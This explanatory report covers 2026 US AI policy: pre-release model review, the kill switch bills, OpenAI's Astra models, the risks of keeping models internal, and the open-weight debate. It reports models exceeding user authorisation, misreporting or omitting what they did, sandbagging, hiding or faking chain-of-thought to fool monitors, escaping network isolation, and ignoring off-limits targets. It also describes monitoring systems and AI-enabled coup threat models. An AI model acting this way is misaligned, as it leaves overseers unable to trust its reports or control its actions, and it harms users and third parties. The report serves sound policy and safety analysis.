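Both episodes happened while the government was developing a new process for reviewing models before release. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out.

Trump had nearly signed a stronger version of the order in May. The White House invited technology executives to the Oval Office, then cancelled the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry figures. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, the loudest objection was that reviews would slow American companies in their race with China. Others feared that a voluntary system would become a licensing system. The draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. The final order cut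 this to at most 30, which Sacks called "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release.

A participating developer submits its model to the government for testing. The NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence, leads the work on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and its director decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks understood the process would apply only to a big jump in hacking ability, as with Mythos, and not to every new version. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval.

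The 30 days run only until the first trusted partners get the model, not until the public does, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may keep it to themselves. An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that a developer and the government might never agree on a public release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* noted that the order also gave no criteria for choosing partners.

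There is good reason to classify the benchmark, because a foreign agency that saw it could work out which kinds of attack American officials can and can't detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepted this but objected that no outsider could tell whether the NSA applied its threshold consistently. The order didn't require an unclassified summary, even for Congress. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish how many models the NSA had tested, how many it had designated, and how long each restriction lasted.

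By contrast, another writer on Just Security argued that the review should be compulsory. Companies that cooperate willingly are probably not the most worrying ones, and a voluntary system cannot bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. The June letter showed that the government could sometimes compel a company, but only by stretching a law written for another purpose.

### Who chose the partners

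On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the claim that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, needed government approval. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

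That reply does not really contradict the report, because a company can join a programme voluntarily and still need officials' final approval for its list of partners. The executive order had already given the government a role in choosing partners, and OpenAI had shared its list in June. CNBC's sources added that officials could reject a partner, but nobody confirmed this on the record.

The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. They finished it in August, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October. Conner (2026) noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that the public therefore could not tell which models the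 framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos Preview.

Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two verdicts are not independent. The centre is close to the Democratic Party, but people on the right reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, cites its writer's earlier warning that the order would create an involuntary approval system and says the warning proved correct.

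"Licensing" is a fair word for what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for permission and got it. It is less certain that the word describes a lasting system, since the evidence is two models in one summer. Secrecy is the bigger problem, because outsiders can't check even honest decisions. Conner imagined an administration that approved the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence of anything like that, but if it did happen, outsiders would have no published rule to cite and might never learn of the decision.

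Conner accepted that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model quickly, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He asked Congress to openly grant a temporary power to stop such models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

### The Secure AI Act and the "kill switch" bill

Two bills introduced in July would each have supplied part of what the administration lacked in June.

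Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (the Secure AI Act), which would require developers to give the NSA a frontier model for testing at least 21 days before releasing it. The NSA would get the weights and the software needed to run them, and operators of critical infrastructure could test their own systems against the model in a secure setting. A company that failed to hand over its model would be notified and have seven days to comply before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

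Under the bill, the NSA could advise on a model's release but not forbid it. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the American law firm King & Spalding, describes the result as a compulsory checkpoint without a licence. It also notes that the bill has no provision for cases where the NSA needs more than 21 days. The bill's text raises two other difficulties. The NSA would hold an extra copy of every leading model, which spies would want to steal. A company that missed the deadline could avoid the fine only by withdrawing the model from sale and then submitting it, but a developer that had already published the weights could not fully withdraw it.

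The bill would not have changed much in June, because Anthropic had already shown Fable 5 to the government and the jailbreak came to light only after release. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the June problem more directly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a developer $20 million a day.

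The department would be able to stop a model for everyone, without pretending that the problem was foreign users. But the bill has some odd gaps, judging by Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, Fable 5 would not have been covered three days after its release. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

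Congress had passed neither bill by early December. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, though Lieu hoped to get it through before the session ended. The Secure AI Act had no cosponsors by early August, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), and King & Spalding's lawyers did not expect it to pass in time. Warner later introduced a different AI security bill with two other Democrats. Both July bills will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

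By then they will be competing with stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act | Receive a model 21 days before release and give advice | Introduced in July, not passed |
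| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Block a dangerous model, relying on independent testers | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, without her original Republican partner |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before every release of an advanced model | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Place its own testers inside companies and block models that fall below set standards | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

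Hashim and his co-authors thought the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's existing practice into law. That would be an improvement in one respect, because the public could read the rules.

Anthropic, which has the most direct experience of an order, sent Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a much narrower power. Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak, the June order would have failed that test by a wide margin. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible check on officials, but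 a hearing might take too long in a real emergency. The threshold also deserves some suspicion because Anthropic wrote it soon after being subject to an order itself.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and an exit poll found that AI and data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the 290 and 67 needed to override a presidential veto. Any of these bills will therefore need either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans. Trump dismissed the AI companies' own calls for regulation in September.

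## GPT-6 Astra and models kept inside the company

Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview applied mainly to customers. In August 2026 OpenAI also restricted its own staff's work on Astra, a model it was still developing, because it feared what the model might do to other people's computers. OpenAI released Astra in September with limits on its hacking skills, then decided against releasing the next version. By November some people at OpenAI and Anthropic were questioning whether the companies should release their strongest models at all.

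### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. It counts a model as High in cybersecurity if the model can build working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely, or give meaningful help with a complex, stealthy hack of a company or industrial site. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

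According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model also reaches the Critical level if it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened (strongly defended) critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

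High and Critical models differ mainly in how much of an attack a person has to carry out. A High model can help a skilled attacker, so most of the danger comes from customers. A Critical model can run the whole attack, so it could do serious damage during a test in which nobody means any harm. OpenAI therefore requires stronger safeguards during a Critical model's development as well as before its release. The definitions leave room for judgement because they don't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a hardened system must be.

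### The August pauses

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from tests run over the previous few days. It tightened its rules at once instead of waiting for a firm result. This was sensible because the accident it feared could have happened during the tests needed to get that result.

OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights. Automated monitors began checking everything Astra did with tools, even during training, and could alert staff to interrupt it.

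Other pauses were already under way because of July's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. The halt applied to the latest models the company meant to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and many smaller jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

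OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) still described it as what may have been the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but did not say how much time it had lost. It released Astra less than four weeks after first warning about the model.

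### Rules for OpenAI's own staff

Until that summer, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal uses it considered riskiest. Under the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

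OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, lists what the company required internally for Astra and similar models:

- stricter isolation from other systems;
- encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that engineers save during training;
- monitoring of the full record of every task, including the chain of thought;
- alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and which it must pass before staff can use it.

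Encrypting the checkpoints also makes the model harder to steal, which is the danger RAND's security levels address. The other measures are mainly meant to control the model itself.

OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it did so undetected. It could also sometimes evade the monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

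OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. This is somewhat reassuring about how Astra normally behaves. But it also means that OpenAI's monitoring works less well when Astra is trying to evade it, which is when monitoring is most needed.

### Astra without its full hacking skills

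On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given any model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company made a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, that had become public only between June and August. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Working with outside or in-house experts, OpenAI also found that Astra could discover new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combine them into working attacks.

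These were OpenAI's own results, for Astra with the access that approved security professionals would get. The public got a more restricted version, which would help with defensive tasks but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access received GPT-6 Astra first, on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days.

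| User | Help with cybersecurity at launch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paying users and developers | Defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but no exploit creation |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Less than other users get, with closer monitoring |
| A small group of alpha testers | Advanced security work |
| Members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders | Advanced security work, but only after the alpha testers |

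OpenAI thus withheld some of the model's abilities from the public instead of the whole model, much as Anthropic had done by releasing Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5. This lets far more people benefit than Project Glasswing did, but it depends on the safeguards working. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also runs separate filters, which may catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

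The safeguards also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, might have to review a flagged action before the model continued. Through the API, the task stops, so a false alarm could end a job that a company had left Astra running overnight.

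OpenAI also based its case for release on Astra's behaviour. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the company gave each model very hard tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

Britain's AISI, which had also tested Mythos Preview, got much less reassuring results from simulated tests before Astra's release, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. It sometimes continued after being told that the target was off limits, and sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds but did it anyway.

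AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. Astra is also a better hacker than Sol, so it would probably complete more of the attacks it started even if it were no more willing to start them. But greater skill doesn't explain why it ignored explicit limits. OpenAI had designed its own test around a failure it had just spent weeks correcting, so Astra's perfect score may be weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations.

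### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the release because the model had failed its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

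Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off behind the first fault. OpenAI had made the model more persistent, so it gave up less often before finishing a task. Persistence helps a model work around a missing file, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is a permission the user has not given. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes used outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe.

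Vetting customers would not have solved this problem, because even a bank with honest staff and excellent security would have received a model that exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it had done.

OpenAI shelved the release but planned to keep refining the underlying system while it looked for the cause of the faults. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests that staff may work with models that customers can't use.

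Seven weeks later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the model for users' hardest projects. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it took full control of the targeted software in 53.5% of attempts on a test using recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated it Critical and made its default limits stricter, which left it less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. In tests by the security company Irregular, no model, including GPT-6.2 Astra, managed to attack a fully protected target.

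GPT-6.2 Astra also had faults similar to those of the version OpenAI had shelved. It more often left out obstacles it had met when reporting on its work, and in early tests it resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and was still investigating the omissions. The public never had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can't judge how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is.

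### The argument for never releasing some models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. These models were reportedly far stronger than any on sale. In internal tests, staff had found them difficult and sometimes impossible to control, and some models had hidden their reasoning or written false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

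Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem. Others wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or to stop training new ones altogether. The argument for internal use is that a company has few staff and can closely watch both them and the models. Millions of customers would give a model many more chances to cause harm, and some would try to make it do so.

Axios cited more than two dozen unnamed sources, including employees with direct knowledge of what releasing the models would mean and people outside the two companies. Readers can't tell how many of them had worked on the models, or what share of either company's staff agreed with them. The article included no test results for the unreleased models. Sworn testimony would resolve much of this uncertainty, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quoted Representative Greg Casar,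 a Democrat from Texas, who thought that Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees".

Some of the article's claims fit what the companies had already said publicly. OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and Anthropic's head of alignment had written in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases.

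### "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe"

Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. This reply is persuasive because an internal model had reached outside systems without any customer's help. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in July's break-in at Hugging Face.

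Staff may also give a model more freedom than customers can. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November, OpenAI said employees could connect internal models to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Besides damaging files, as a customer's model might, a model with access to OpenAI's code could interfere with the systems that train and monitor its successors.

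A model can be dangerous before anyone uses it. On 20 September, a model still in training gained limited access to the internet from a network that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

One advantage of internal use is that staff can find faults before the public encounters them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model that could work on difficult problems for long periods. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests. This is a good reason to keep a model inside the company for a while, but a weaker reason to keep it there permanently, because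 the trial also exposed the company to a model that its tests had wrongly passed.

### Limits on training

If an internal model can do serious harm, a company may need to limit what it trains as well as what it sells. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He wanted leading developers to agree on limits that none would cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. One possible condition for going further was a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring.

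He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better predictions. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

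The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, measured on its own unpublished code:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| Model that began to solve open mathematical problems | About 0.76 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Such a measure might warn developers of a dangerous ability before they have thought of a test for it. But the link between scores and abilities is a pattern one company observed in its own models. Pachocki conceded that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, and that letting a model reason before it answers makes it more capable without improving its score.

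Scores from different companies are also not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their scores per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would appear to have reached Pachocki's danger range although it was no better than the first. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment was not hard.

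In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman raised two more serious problems. A developer could deliberately worsen its model's perplexity while losing little useful ability. And a limit on perplexity after the first stage of training would not restrict later stages. Those stages include reinforcement learning, which Axios' sources partly blamed for models that get around safety rules. Stein-Perlman preferred to cap how much computing developers could use.

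Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The early reports did not mention any other developer agreeing to the idea. Sam Altman supported it, and on 30 November OpenAI added that developers should prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. It said it would rather give up building superhuman AI than risk humanity losing control, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The proposal remains a statement of intent until there is a numerical limit and a way to check compliance. But it does address the models that OpenAI keeps for itself, which a restriction on release would not affect.

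### Power without public scrutiny

If only a company's own staff can use the strongest AI in the world, people outside might be alarmed even if the AI is perfectly safe, because the company gains an advantage they can't measure or share. Stix and her co-authors, several of them at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, explained how such a company could gather power unnoticed. It could use its internal models to speed up its own research, with each model helping to build a better one, and pull far ahead of its rivals and governments.

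*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. A coup has traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. AI systems could remove that check if they did the same work and obeyed only the head of a government or company. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into a model that other institutions later came to depend on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI abilities that help with a coup, such as hacking, planning or weapons design.

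Keeping a model internal makes the last of these dangers worse almost by definition. It also makes a secret loyalty harder to discover, because fewer people can examine the model. But how dangerous this is depends on how far ahead the internal model is. A three-month lead over several competitors gives a company some commercial advantage but little chance of taking power, while a three-year lead with a model that can improve its successors would be much more dangerous. Outsiders would have trouble telling how large the lead was, because the model is secret.

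Public release is only a partial remedy. Most people who use GPT-6 Astra get a version without its strongest hacking skills, on OpenAI's machines and under OpenAI's rules. They can see roughly how capable the model is and report faults, but OpenAI still controls the full version. Publishing its weights would spread its abilities much further, including to criminals.

Letting outside evaluators examine internal models can restore some scrutiny. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research. AISI's testing was valuable because the results complicated OpenAI's own account of how well Astra follows limits. But an evaluator who tests a model for two weeks learns how it behaves, not what the company does with it afterwards. To guard against an abuse of power, evaluators would also need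 to see who was using the model and for what.

Stix and her co-authors recommended that companies adopt rules for internal use, set up a board to oversee it, and share key information with governments. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted audits to check models for secret loyalties, and rules that stop models from helping anyone with a coup. They also proposed sharing powerful abilities among several independent institutions, so that no group had sole access. Sharing access conflicts with confining a dangerous model to as few places as possible. Giving access to a second company, a legislature and a court would create more opportunities for theft and misuse, but would make it harder for one chief executive to use the model unchecked.

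Some people interviewed by Mills favoured limited products, which would let outsiders benefit from an internal model without using it freely. A company could sell tools for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, and keep the general model to itself. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic have already published mathematical proofs produced with the help of unreleased models. Other mathematicians can check these proofs without access to the models, but they can't ask the models about their own problems. The company also decides which fields get tools first.

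Governments are dependent in the same way, on a larger scale. Business Standard reported that on 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and individuals. He asked member states to agree within a year on a framework with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. If that oversight covered only models on sale, a company could keep its best model exempt by not selling it.

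## The 2026 campaign against limits on open-weight models

In the summer of 2026, while the US government was setting up its review of new closed models, some officials also wanted to restrict open-weight models from China. Technology companies campaigned against this, and more than 270 companies and organisations signed a public letter defending open weights. The measures officials discussed were mostly meant to stop Americans from using Chinese models. None of those reported in the press would have barred an American developer from publishing its own weights, as SB 1047 could have.

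### What officials considered

The Trump administration had already considered several restrictions in 2025, but officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all of them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). By July 2026 some opponents of restrictions, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and officials more worried about national security had become more vocal. The Decoder, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the options now included sanctions and a ban on cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made his own proposal on 29 July.

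| Measure | Intended effect | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, a trade blacklist | Americans would need a licence to deal with the listed Chinese laboratories | Commerce Department, 2025; officials again in 2026 |
| Order on hosting | American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches | White House, 2025 |
| Supply-chain rules | The Commerce Department could act against Chinese open models as a supply-chain risk | Commerce Department, 2025 |
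| Security advisory | Companies would be discouraged from using Chinese models, but still free to do so | NSA and the White House cyber office, 2025 |
| Cloud ban | American cloud companies could not do business with Chinese makers of open models | Officials, 2026 |
| Contractor ban | Federal contractors could not use Chinese models | Cotton, 2026 |

Several of these would have been bans in practice. Few companies would have hosted a model if they had to guarantee it was secure, because no company can honestly do so. The Entity List is an awkward tool here because it normally restricts what Americans send to a foreign company, and someone who downloads a model sends nothing. To use it, officials would have had to stretch export law again, as they did with Fable 5 in June.

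Officials also disagreed about what they were trying to prevent. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused foreign companies of exploiting American models, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026). His complaint was about distillation. Others worried about hidden flaws in Chinese models, or about American companies coming to depend on them. Misuse by criminals, the main subject of the argument over LLaMA, had become a secondary concern.

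### Kimi K3

The dispute escalated on 16 July, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry tests at a much lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Moonshot at first offered it only as a hosted model but promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Lawfare noted that Kimi K3 placed third in the world in one general ranking, second in another, and first in a ranking of web programming. Moonshot conceded that the model still trailed the strongest proprietary ones.

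On 23 July the British and American government testing bodies published a joint evaluation that found Kimi K3's hacking abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. A model can therefore rival the best American products for ordinary office and programming work without being nearly as dangerous as Mythos Preview.

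It is also too large for most people to run, even if they can download it. At four bits per weight, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $450,000 at $25,000 each. A cloud company could run it for thousands of customers, which is why several of the proposed measures targeted hosting.

### The letter of 24 July

Start-ups responded first, when more than 200 of them wrote to Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 22 July to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, 25 larger companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that became the centre of the campaign. Microsoft helped organise it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it.

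The signatories first argue that open models make AI cheaper. A business can adapt an open model without paying for training and use expensive closed models only for problems that need them. Competition between many suppliers should also push prices down. This argument is persuasive for routine work, which makes up most use of AI. But it supports publishing cheap models that are good enough for that work, so it has little bearing on whether a developer should publish a model with exceptional hacking or biological skills.

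They also argue that open weights give customers control. A company can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its needs and avoid depending on a single supplier. Anthropic's customers had recently lost access to Fable 5 on the same day the Commerce Department's order arrived in June. Neither Anthropic nor the government could have taken away a model that was already on the customers' own servers. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the fear of new limits was reasonable after that episode. But this permanence also worries supporters of limits, because nobody can take the model away from a criminal either.

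The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face's experience that month supports them, since closed models had refused to help its staff analyse a break-in. The case shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but it does not show that defenders gain more than attackers when everyone has the same model. Project Glasswing had found flaws far faster than volunteers could repair them, and that imbalance would help an attacker with an equally good open model.

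The argument about single points of failure is the most original of the four. If the world relies on a few closed models, one breach or hidden fault could affect everyone, and outsiders might not be able to detect it. The signatories are right that closed models are not safe by default, as the Hugging Face break-in also showed. But popular open models can create the same problem. If hundreds of companies build products on one Chinese model with a hidden flaw, all those products will have the flaw.

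The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of the weights on release and altered copies are hard to trace or reverse. They argue against prohibition, which most of their opponents would also reject. Whether to require tests before release is a harder question, and on this they say only that protections should be "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Under that standard, as with the marginal-risk method, the evidence may come too late.

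The letter also defends distillation, which the signatories describe as a common and legitimate way to improve models. They would deal with unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". The letter doesn't mention China, as a second article in Just Security pointed out, although Chinese models were the reason for the dispute. The omission made the letter easier to sign, because a company could support American open models in principle without saying whether a bank or a power station should run Kimi K3.

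### Who signed, and what they sell

Google and OpenAI joined the signatories over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's copy of the letter showed more than 270 the next day. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign.

Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models:

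- Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed, and publishes open models of its own.
- Dell sells the servers that a company needs to run a model on its own premises.
- Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing and can host open models without paying a developer for them.
- Mistral, Meta and Reflection develop open models, while Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that use them.

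Some signatories also buy AI on a large scale. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, a defence contractor, had argued publicly that open models running in customers' own data centres would help control costs, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. DoorDash, a delivery company that also signed, was already using several Chinese models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation have less money at stake and had supported openness for years.

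The closed laboratories had at least as much to gain from restrictions. A congressional investigation later found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, a difference that is hard to sustain if customers are free to switch. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed Axios source, described as close to the administration, claimed that these laboratories or their allies came to officials with an idea for banning open models every three to five months. That claim rests on one person's account, and the term "allies" is vague.

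On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning officials about powerful open models. OpenAI signed the letter a few days later. The two positions can be reconciled, because OpenAI publishes an open model itself and told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". It wanted a national framework for evaluating new models, though it had not explained how this would apply to open ones. The letter opposes only "premature" restrictions, so a company can sign it and still support restrictions later.

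### Amodei's answer

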